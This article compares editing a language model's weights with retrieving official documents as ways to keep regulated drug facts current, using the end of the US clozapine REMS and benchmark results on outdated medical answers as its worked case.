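# Keeping Regulated Facts Current in Deployed Language Models: Weight Editing and Retrieval Compared

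## How regulated facts change and why models fall behind

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by predicting text from patterns in its training documents. Training stops on some date, and people then use the model for months or years. Many of their questions concern medicines, law or taxes, where the right answer depends on official decisions that keep changing. Developers have several ways to update a deployed model, and each has advocates. In medicine, the choice affects patient safety, because an answer that was correct in January can be wrong in July even though its wording hasn't changed.

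A regulated fact is a statement whose current truth depends on an official act with a date and a jurisdiction. Examples include a drug's approved uses and any boxed warning, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label. These facts change on a particular day because an authority has decided to change them. Most medical knowledge changes more gradually, as evidence on a treatment builds up over years, and specialists can reasonably disagree about when opinion shifted.

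A regulated fact has an official source, and usually one document outranks the others. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the authority for medicines. Its running table of new drugs, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026), gives an approved use for each, but the agency notes that this column is for presentation only and refers readers to the drug's latest label for the actual conditions of use. The FDA also has the legal power to require safety changes to a label. It cites this power, section 505(o)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in its *Safety Labeling Change Notification* to the company responsible for Clozaril, a brand of the antipsychotic clozapine.

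The fact also has an effective date, a territory and a set of products it applies to. US labels record all of these in machine-readable form. For example, the file for Aurobindo Pharma's generic clozapine, *CLOZAPINE tablets, for oral use* (2025), has a version number (15), an effective date (17 December 2025), a country code and a code for each tablet. Product scope is easy to overlook. The brand-name version, Clozaril, comes in 25 mg and 100 mg tablets, but Aurobindo also lists 50 mg and 200 mg, so a list of Clozaril's strengths is incomplete for clozapine as a whole.

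The authority can also extend a regulated fact or withdraw it, sometimes quickly. In 2025 FDA approved Blujepa, a new antibiotic, for urinary tract infections and later for gonorrhoea. It also approved Jascayd for one scarring lung disease and, later that year, for another. Both cases come from FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), which also gives the annual counts. The agency's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, meaning drugs new to the US market, against a ten-year average of about 47. Including new dosage forms and formulations of older drugs, the total was 123 products, not counting some kinds of application, such as those that add a use to an existing drug. FDA has approved novel drugs faster in 2026, reaching its 46th of the year on 9 October.

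FDA records changes to the safety text of drug labels separately, in its *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) database*. The database covers changes since January 2016 to boxed warnings, contraindications and other precautions, whether the company or the agency initiated them. Legal and tax rules change in much the same way, since a legislature or tax authority sets a rule for one territory from a given date and may later repeal it.

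### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine, on the US market since 1989, treats schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils, which leaves patients vulnerable to serious and sometimes fatal infections. Doctors check for it with a blood test called the absolute neutrophil count (ANC).

In September 2015 the FDA approved a safety programme, called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), for all clozapine products. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and pharmacists had to verify the patient's enrolment and blood count before dispensing the drug.

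The programme ended in steps. On 19 November 2024, two advisory committees met jointly and concluded that blood-count paperwork and training through the REMS were no longer necessary for safe use. On 24 February 2025, FDA announced in *Information on Clozapine* (2025) that it no longer expected anyone to take part, and it instructed the manufacturers to apply for the programme's formal removal. The removal took effect on 13 June 2025, as FDA (2025) confirmed in a safety communication of 27 August. For about sixteen weeks, the programme formally remained in place although FDA did not expect pharmacies to follow it. In April 2025, it was therefore correct to say that clozapine had a REMS and that FDA did not expect pharmacies to obtain a blood count.

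| | Under the REMS | Since 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | | |
| Enrolment of prescribers, pharmacies and patients | Required | Not required |
| Pharmacist's check of the blood count before dispensing | Required | Not required |
| Prescriber's reports of blood counts to the programme | Required | Not required |
| **What stayed** | | |
| Boxed warning about severe neutropenia | On the label | On the label, with revised text |
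| Advice to monitor blood counts | Weekly for 6 months, every 2 weeks to month 12, then monthly | The same |

The lower half of the table matters as much as the upper half. FDA's assessment is that the risk never reaches zero and that prescribers should keep testing. The testing schedule comes from the brand's current label, FDA's *CLOZARIL® (clozapine) tablets, for oral use*, revised in June 2025. Clozapine's manufacturers had already told pharmacies that the testing frequencies would not change, in a notice available as the American College of Clinical Pharmacy's *Clozapine Update April 2025* (2025). The label still carries a boxed warning but lists it among the sections that changed in June, so a model that recites the old warning word for word is out of date even though its main message is right.

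The clozapine REMS has not been reinstated. *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination* (Rubio, 2026), an interview of 8 October 2026, discusses why doctors still prescribe the drug too rarely more than a year after the programme ended. But FDA's own information page kept an earlier passage below the February 2025 announcement. It describes the REMS in the present tense, as a programme that "ensures optimal patient monitoring", so a reader who starts there would learn the superseded rule.

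None of this applies outside the United States. *Clozapine* (2025), published by Italy's medicines agency, AIFA, is a letter to health professionals dated 8 September 2025 in which the manufacturers and the European Medicines Agency set out a lighter schedule. Patients are tested weekly for 18 weeks, monthly until the end of the first year, and then every 12 weeks, or once a year if they have gone two years without neutropenia. A patient in the third year of treatment without neutropenia therefore has twelve tests a year under the American label and one under the European advice. For most patients with a neutrophil count between 500 and 999 per microlitre, the American label recommends interrupting treatment and resuming it once the count is back to 1,000. The European instruction is to stop at once and never give the drug to that patient again.

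The European change rests on evidence that the danger is concentrated early in treatment, which raised doubts about the need for prolonged intensive testing (European Medicines Agency, 2026). The Egyptian Drug Authority announced a similar revision in a February 2026 letter, *Clozapine* (2026), five months after the European one. How often a clozapine patient needs a blood test therefore currently depends on the country, and a model that gives one answer without naming a country may be wrong for that patient.

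### Why a trained model falls behind

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. Statements that recur in the documents affect many of these weights, and the same weights affect answers on quite different subjects. The model therefore has no entry for clozapine that an engineer could look up and correct. What it has learned also has no date, country or product code attached, unless the text included one and the model learned the connection.

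The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain no new documents. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) gathered the published details for several models in *Facts Fade Fast*. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data up to October 2023 and released it in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3.3 had a cutoff of December 2023 and came out a year later. Neither model's training data can contain the clozapine decisions of 2025. Newer models have later cutoffs, but the delay before release means that they are already out of date when people start using them, and they become more outdated the longer they stay in use.

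Scale is the main obstacle to retraining a model whenever a fact changes. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, while the clozapine change fills a few paragraphs. At the 2025 rate, FDA approves a product about every three days, so a developer who retrained for each approval would never finish, even without counting safety changes or other countries. Every full retraining also produces a different model, and someone would have to test all its other answers again.

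Developers periodically train new models on newer documents, but these models can still repeat outdated rules. For almost ten years, articles, pharmacy manuals and hospital web pages could describe the clozapine REMS as binding. Text describing its end has had far less time to accumulate, and training does not automatically favor the newer statement over the more frequent one.

### Outdated answers in eight models

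*Facts Fade Fast* directly tests that worry, though on research conclusions rather than drug labels. Vladika and colleagues used systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which gathers the studies on a medical question and weighs them together. Cochrane often updates a review when new evidence arrives, and the update sometimes reaches a different conclusion. The researchers collected the review abstracts published from 2000 to January 2024 and had a small OpenAI model turn each one into a question labeled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

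This gave 16,501 question-and-answer pairs. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of these, a third. Two annotators, one a physician, checked and corrected all 512 labels by hand. In a random sample of 100 from the full set, they judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct. The researchers then put the questions to eight models without any supporting documents. For the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, they compared the models' answers with both the outdated and the latest verdicts.

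| Model | Agreement with outdated verdicts (F1) | Agreement with latest verdicts (F1) | Share of answers giving the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
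| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

F1 is a score out of 100. For each label, it combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of that label's true cases it identifies. The researchers averaged the scores over the three labels.

The main result, in the last column, is that between 32% and 41% of answers gave a verdict that Cochrane had since replaced. A program choosing among the three labels at random would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so Llama and OLMo did no worse than chance, and both agreed better with the latest verdicts than with the old ones. The other six agreed better with the old ones, though some margins were so small that a different sample of 512 questions might erase them. All eight did poorly against the latest verdicts, but a wrong answer can come from misreading the question as well as from outdated knowledge. Vladika and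 colleagues acknowledge this, though they report that outdated references were the most common explanation when they read the models' answers.

The pattern over time is better evidence. Across five of the models, average scores on the full set were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Training cutoffs cannot explain this, since they fell in 2023 and most of the latest verdicts are older than that. In many cases the training data probably included the new conclusion, yet the models still gave the old one. Because the developers of OLMo 2 publish its training data, the researchers could count how often each review's title occurs there. Titles of older reviews occur more often, and the count falls almost steadily from year to year. The researchers suggest that models learn the older finding more firmly because it is repeated more. This is plausible, but they did not test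 it by training a model with the proportions changed.

When asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of a severe bowel disease in very premature babies, Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. The review's 2023 update had changed the conclusion to not enough information, more than a year before the model was released in January 2025.

PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral bear on a cheaper alternative to full retraining. Their developers had used continued training, further training of an existing model on new material, with large numbers of biomedical papers. That material included the Cochrane abstracts, and both models still gave the outdated verdict in about 37% of cases. Feeding a model the literature wholesale brings in the superseded reviews along with the current ones. (These are small models by present standards, and training on a selection of current documents might do better.)

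These findings apply only partly to drug labels. A Cochrane verdict has no legal effect and no effective date, and the eight models date from August 2023 to January 2025, so the percentages should not be read as error rates for the models people use in late 2026. The mechanism does transfer, since a rule like the clozapine REMS, long in force and widely described, is the sort of fact for which old text outnumbers new. In a small further experiment, Vladika and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, and added the abstract of the first paper returned to each prompt. F1 against the latest verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points in the five models they tried, but the best model reached only 42.

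### Three remedies and four measures

Weight editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), finds documents relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. A correction memory stores individual updates outside the original weights, and the system consults it when a question seems to concern one of them.

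Researchers compare such methods using four measures, each a percentage of test questions. Suppose the update is one question, "Must a US pharmacist check a blood count before dispensing clozapine?", with the new answer "no".

| Measure | What it counts | A clozapine question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | New answers to the question used for the update | Must a US pharmacist check a blood count before dispensing clozapine? | No |
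| Generalization | New answers when the question is reworded | Can a US pharmacy hand over clozapine without seeing the patient's neutrophil result? | Yes |
| Portability | Correct answers to questions that depend on the new fact | Can a US pharmacy that never enrolled in the REMS order clozapine from a wholesaler? | Yes |
| Locality | Answers unrelated to the update that stay as they were | What is the recommended starting dose of clozapine? | 12.5 mg once or twice daily |

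Reliability alone is a weak test because a model can pass it by repeating one sentence. The reworded question is a stronger test because the correct reply switches from no to yes. Portability measures ripple effects, which are the changes in other answers that logically follow from a changed fact.

How hard locality is to achieve depends on which questions the tester picks. An update about clozapine is unlikely to change a model's answer about the capital of France. A harder test uses questions close to the update whose answers should stay the same, such as whether an American patient in the third month of treatment still needs weekly blood tests (yes), or how often a patient in Italy needs them. An update that made a model treat blood tests as obsolete would get full marks for reliability and could lead to a patient's death.

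Locality measures whether the updated model gives the same answers as it did before the update, not whether those answers are correct. If the model had the Italian schedule wrong before the update, a perfect locality score means it still has the schedule wrong.

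## The case for editing the model's weights

A model's outdated answers come from its weights, so advocates of weight editing argue for correcting the weights. Retraining for every change is impractical, so editing methods such as the one in *HiEdit* (2026) aim to change only the outdated answer.

A model given the current rule in its prompt still has the superseded rule in its weights, and sometimes follows the old one. A successful edit removes this conflict. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gives the conflict as a reason for wanting new facts inside the model, along with the cost of drawing on a large collection of documents for every question. An edited model also answers without a search, which could miss the relevant document.

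Editing the weights doesn't make answers take longer, because the edited matrix is the same size as the original and the model does the same number of calculations with it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) list this as an advantage in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, although they criticize weight editing and found that it damages a model's other abilities. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), by contrast, criticizes correction memories for adding computation to each answer and scaling poorly to large numbers of edits.

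An edited model also works offline. A clinic without a reliable connection can receive the update as a new file of weights. It could instead keep the official documents on its own computer, but it would have to maintain the documents and the search software as well as the model.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which set a pattern that many later editing methods follow. ROME treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Given the subject and the relation, the model should supply the object.

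The researchers first looked for where a model recalls such a fact. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each token every layer adds to a running vector, a long list of numbers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network works on the vector at a single token.

Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran each statement normally, then with random noise added to the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one internal vector restored to its original value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward networks at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only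 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

The last step of a feed-forward network multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W to give an output v. ROME treats the matrix as a memory in which the key k represents the subject and the value v carries what the model has learned about it. One matrix holds many such pairs, so changing it for one key can affect others.

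To edit a fact, the program needs k∗, the key the model uses for the subject. It feeds the model fifty short texts, each a random opening followed by the subject's name, and records the vector that reaches W at the last token of the name. The opening words alter this vector, so the program averages the fifty results.

It also needs a value, v∗, that will produce the new answer. It keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts a vector in small steps to find one that makes the model complete the statement with the new object when it replaces the layer's normal output. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its city.

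The program then changes W so that k∗ returns v∗ exactly, while the total squared error over the other stored pairs stays as small as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Here C = KKᵀ is the second-moment matrix of the stored keys, where each column of K is one key. It measures how strongly the keys point along each direction in their space. Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The difference v∗ − Wk∗ is the gap between the wanted output and the current one, and the divisor scales it so that the output for k∗ changes by exactly that gap. For any other key k, the output changes by L times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with k∗. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that are common in keys from ordinary text.

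For example, suppose a memory has two dimensions and W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. We now want the key k∗ = (1, 0) to return v∗ = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so L = (−1, 1). The new matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). A neighbouring key, (0.6, 0.8), might belong to a similar drug. Its overlap with k∗ is 0.6, so it receives 60% of the correction and returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The edit has therefore unintentionally changed the model's output for that drug too.

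Meng and colleagues tested ROME mainly with false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, because a model is unlikely to have learned them already. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, the true answer stayed more probable in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training of one layer on the same statements was just as reliable at making the new answer more probable, but it cut the score for similar subjects to 40.4%. These tests are lenient because they compare only two candidate answers, so a model can pass without producing the new one.

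### Thousands of edits, and keys to protect

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the edited key to return its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best least-squares fit to the old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁, and the gaps between wanted and current outputs as the columns of R, the change to W is

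Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In this version C includes a multiplier, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because small changes to many matrices harm a model less than a large change to one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes the vector that layer 8 should output. It then edits layer 3 to make a sixth of the necessary change, measures what is still missing, edits layer 4 to make a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 makes the remaining change.

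In a test with 10,000 real facts, GPT-J edited with MEMIT correctly answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as the 27.0% before editing. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, reached only 21.0% on the original questions and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make 10,000 edits, or under three seconds per edit. At that rate, one edit for each of the 123 products that the FDA approved in 2025 would take about six minutes, so computing time would not stop a developer of a model this size from keeping up with the regulator.

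MEMIT still trades accuracy on new facts against disturbance of old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes that have no effect on a set of protected keys. An allowed change gives zero when multiplied by K₀, the matrix of those keys, which means it lies in the null space of K₀. They compute a projection matrix P once, then multiply each proposed change by P to remove the part that would disturb the protected keys. When edits are made in sequence, another term in the formula protects the keys of earlier edits.

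In the two-dimensional example, suppose the neighbour (0.6, 0.8) is the only protected key. P then has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). The only allowed change that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) has rows (−1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75). Multiplying these rows by the neighbour gives −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the edit does not move the neighbour.

| Key | Output before | After ROME's edit | After the projected edit |
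|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), the protected neighbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), an unprotected key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The key in the last row has no overlap with the edited one, and ROME left it alone. The projected edit moves it, because it was not on the protected list. Adding it to the list would rule out every possible edit, since two independent keys fill a two-dimensional space. (AlphaEdit's full formula also penalizes large changes. With that penalty the change here would be 39% as large, so the edited key would go only part of the way to its new value, but the protected key would still not move.)

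Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room. Fang and colleagues drew their protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so they treated a direction as free when its eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the protected keys use it, was at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts that resemble the sample. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* describes BetaEdit, a 2026 successor designed to reduce the leakage through these nearly unused directions.

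After 2,000 edits to the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit also lowered the score for neighbouring subjects, from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%.

### Clozapine as subject, relation and object

To use any of these methods for the end of the clozapine programme, someone has to write the change as triples. One triple would have "clozapine" as its subject and "pharmacist's blood-count check before dispensing" as its relation, and its object would change from "required" to "not required". The enrolment of prescribers, pharmacies and patients would need three more triples, and prescribers' reports to the programme would need a fifth. Because the key comes from the name, the brands Clozaril and Versacloz may each need their own set, which would make fifteen edits.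 MEMIT can easily handle that many, but the triples leave out much of what FDA decided.

| Missing from the triple | Official position | A question at risk | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The REMS ended on 13 June 2025 | Did clozapine have a REMS in the United States in 2020? | Yes |
| Jurisdiction | The decision applies only in the United States | Can a UK patient receive clozapine without registering with a monitoring service? | No |
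| Exceptions | US prescribers should keep testing | Does an American patient starting clozapine still need blood tests? | Yes |

It is hard to state what the programme required on a given date, even before its two-step end in 2025. In September 2023, FDA referred to its continuing policy of not enforcing certain aspects of the REMS, so neither "required" nor "not required" describes the situation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the triples MEMIT uses do not cover reasoning about time.

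Jurisdiction is a bigger problem, since the rules now differ widely. In the United Kingdom, only patients registered with the monitoring service for their brand can receive clozapine, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service. New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2026), announced in August that eligible patients will be able to stop mandatory monthly tests after two years of continuous treatment. MEMIT does not accept two different objects for the same subject and relation, so one batch of edits cannot include both the American and the British answer about clozapine.

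A developer could include the country in the subject, as in "clozapine in the United States". The key would then come from the end of that longer phrase, so the edit might not change the answer when a pharmacist in Ohio asks only about clozapine.

If the subject is just "clozapine", the edit is likely to change answers for countries it wasn't meant to cover. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, explain that a conventional model processes text from left to right, so its vector for the subject cannot depend on later words. In a question that begins "Does clozapine in Italy", the model computes the edited key before it reaches the country. Putting the country first may not help much, because ROME averages the key over random openings so that the edit works whatever comes before the name. Later layers do use the country and may still produce the right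 answer, but the edit does not ensure this.

The exceptions are at risk because they are also facts about clozapine. The testing schedule, the starting dose and the boxed warning share clozapine's key, and AlphaEdit cannot protect that key without blocking the edit. ROME penalizes changes in how the model continues "Clozapine is a", which would help the model keep describing clozapine as a drug, but the penalty does not cover blood tests. A developer could add the testing schedule as another edit, but would have to do the same for every other clozapine fact that matters.

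### Continued training

Continued training can use plain text or questions with their answers instead of triples, and this material can include dates, countries and exceptions. The developer also does not have to work out which weights should store the fact. When the material is a fairly small set of examples, developers usually call this fine-tuning.

Customers of a proprietary model can often change its weights only by fine-tuning. OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and gets access to an adjusted model. Wu and colleagues tested five models through these services in 2024. For the medical part, they collected 125 real changes in clinical guidance.

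One of these was the American approval of pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug previously approved only for adults, for children aged six and over. The training question asked for the minimum age, and the test question asked whether pitolisant was an option for a seven-year-old with narcolepsy. For each model, the researchers chose 50 updates that it had not already learned and trained it on them for up to 20 passes.

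| Model | Correct on the training question | Correct on the patient case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |

The OpenAI models learned many of the answers but often failed to apply them. After training, GPT-4o correctly stated that routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, starts at 75 for adults without other conditions. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine based on the old threshold of 60. Across this test and a similar one on renamed software functions, the five models averaged 19% on questions that required them to use an update. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder to learn than new facts because the model has to displace the old answer wherever it occurs. In their test on recent news, which had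 no old answers to displace, the three OpenAI models averaged 73% on reworded questions.

These models also had trouble with dates. After learning that the temperature at a Los Angeles baseball game on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, they gave the same figure when asked about a game in 2030. They should have declined to answer, but no model did so on more than 10% of such questions. Training on plain statements of the news instead of questions and answers did not help. These results give little reason to expect that a model fine-tuned on the end of the clozapine REMS would still answer correctly about the years when the programme was in force.

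The scores are probably a little high, since the researchers reported each model's best result across different lengths of training. But they kept the services' default settings, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. A developer with full access to a current model might do much better.

OpenAI is winding down one of these services, its fine-tuning platform, according to a company email quoted in the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* on its developer forum. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

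### From research models to products

The original editing results came from GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which are both tiny and weak by the standards of late 2026. Research has since moved on to longer sequences of edits, and *HiEdit* cites an earlier method that handles tens of thousands of edits.

Guo and colleagues edit a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Their method fits one new value to many partly masked versions of the same statement, including versions that run from the object back to the subject. In one model, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 20.3% to 83.6%, while published editors for conventional models gained less than three points. The method makes a fact easier to reach from different wordings, but it still treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object.

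This research contains no known example of a deployed product that stays current through weight editing. Researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on openly available models, and Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. They also warned against treating language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings. However, a company could be editing a commercial model without announcing it.

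## The case for retrieving the official text

Advocates of retrieval agree with Meng and colleagues that a language model is a poor authority on facts. They would leave its weights unchanged and put the current official text in the prompt whenever someone asks a question. For an American prescription drug, that text is the label, which *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) calls the legally authoritative document.

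When a system retrieves the official text, developers can update it by replacing a document. Ren and colleagues found that updates kept as text were the quickest to apply and changes to weights were the slowest. The documents also remain usable when the developer switches to a new model, whereas a weight edit applies only to the model it was made in. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep the explicit records authoritative, since each new generation of models has to rebuild its stored knowledge from them.

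With retrieval, an answer can also include a citation to its source. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026) used retrieval to check five drug labels against FDA guidance, and they name traceability as an advantage of the approach. Retrieval doesn't require access to the model's weights, as ROME and MEMIT do, so a hospital that rents a closed model can use it.

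Retrieval also has drawbacks. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) points out that searching takes time, retrieved passages lengthen the prompt and a large index needs storage. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), a paper on weight editing, notes that the answer depends on the quality of the search.

### Should anyone edit facts at all?

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that editing is the wrong way to fix factual errors, however well a particular method performs. Their opinion paper deliberately includes no experiments.

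Pinter and Elhadad point out that a language model is trained to continue text plausibly, so if most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, the model should write that too. It can also give contradictory answers to the same question, because it samples its answers at random. An edit corrects one answer without fixing either problem, and they fear that it encourages people to trust the other answers.

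Wikidata, a public database, listed about 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts change faster than anyone could edit them into a model. Choosing which facts to edit introduces a bias. Editing one fact can also alter rarely mentioned ones, which testers are unlikely to check. Related facts must stay consistent too, but even in systems built from explicit logical rules, working out everything that should change along with one fact is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method.

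Pinter and Elhadad recommend keeping facts in an external store, where updating a fact only means changing a database. They concede that a model can still answer from outdated training even when the prompt contains newer text.

Scale is a weak argument for retrieving regulated facts, because MEMIT is fast enough to keep up with FDA approvals and the regulator has already decided which changes matter. The arguments about rare facts and consistency are stronger, because many generic drugs get little discussion and the end of the clozapine REMS changed some rules but not the testing schedule.

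Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, reply that editing is necessary because deployed models should be able to learn new facts and developers should be able to control a model's individual beliefs. A document store can't provide some of that control, such as removing sensitive information from the weights. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) adds that a model may relate facts to each other better when they are stored in its weights, which would help with indirect questions. But it also reports a substantial gap between what its models could answer from memory and what they could answer with the right text in front of them.

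Hase and colleagues themselves list twelve open problems with editing. One is missing context, since an edit usually consists of a question and a new answer, with no source or supporting evidence. A retrieved passage from a drug label can come with its source, date and surrounding text. Their reply therefore defends editing better as a research goal than as a way to keep drug facts current today. Later critics have gone further than Pinter and Elhadad. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) rejects editing in favour of text in the prompt, and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises the possibility that successful edits rely on hidden shortcuts in the network instead of changing the model's stored knowledge.

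### From a clozapine label to an answer

Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants a model to answer questions about clozapine from official documents.

A retrieval system first has to collect the official labels. FDA's searchable database, FDALabel, has more than 155,000 labels taken from the agency's archive of structured files. Each file has a set-id, an identifier that stays the same across versions of one company's label, along with a version number and an effective date. A drug's name is not enough to find the right file. The Pediatric Trials Network (2026) warns that DailyMed, the National Library of Medicine's label site, may list several entries for one drug, and tells readers to match the formulation, strength and manufacturer. DailyMed provides the current label, while Drugs@FDA also has archived ones.

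A program then splits each label into passages. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, describe typical rules, which they used in a system for British clinical guidelines. Their program cuts documents at the main headings. It divides passages longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, with a 50-token overlap between the parts, and merges passages shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. In the hospital's system, every passage should keep its label's set-id, version, date and country, because the later steps work with passages rather than whole labels.

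The program indexes the passages in two ways. Keyword search usually relies on a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight:

IDF(q) = ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

N is the number of passages, and n is the number that contain the word q. In an index of 10,195 passages, the size of the one Lewis and colleagues built, a word found in ten passages has a weight of 6.9, and one found in 5,000 has a weight of 0.7. The brand name "Versacloz" therefore counts for much more than "patient". BM25 also accounts for how often the word occurs in a passage and how long the passage is.

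Search by meaning uses an embedding model to turn the question and each passage into vectors of length one. The dot product of the question's vector and a passage's vector measures their similarity. A question about a "white cell test" can then match a passage on the "absolute neutrophil count", even though the two phrases share no words.

The system then filters the passages by country, product and date. The date filter keeps a passage if its rule had taken effect by the date in question and had not yet ended. The table shows how the filters work for three questions about the American rules.

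| Passage | Territory | From | Until | 2020 | April 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The REMS requires a blood-count check before dispensing | US | September 2015 | 13 June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDA no longer expects participation in the REMS | US | 24 February 2025 | 13 June 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| FDA has removed the REMS | US | 13 June 2025 | – | No | No | Yes |
| Lighter testing schedule | EU | 8 September 2025 | – | No | No | No |

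For April 2025, between the two steps of the programme's end, the system needs both of the first two passages.

The program then ranks the remaining passages. Lewis and colleagues merged the keyword and meaning lists by giving each passage a score of w/(k + rank) from each list, where w is the list's weight and k is a constant, and adding the two scores. With both weights at 1 and k at 60, a passage ranked second on both lists scores 0.0323, slightly more than a passage ranked first on one and fourth on the other (0.0320). A slower model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each of the top passages and puts the passages in their final order.

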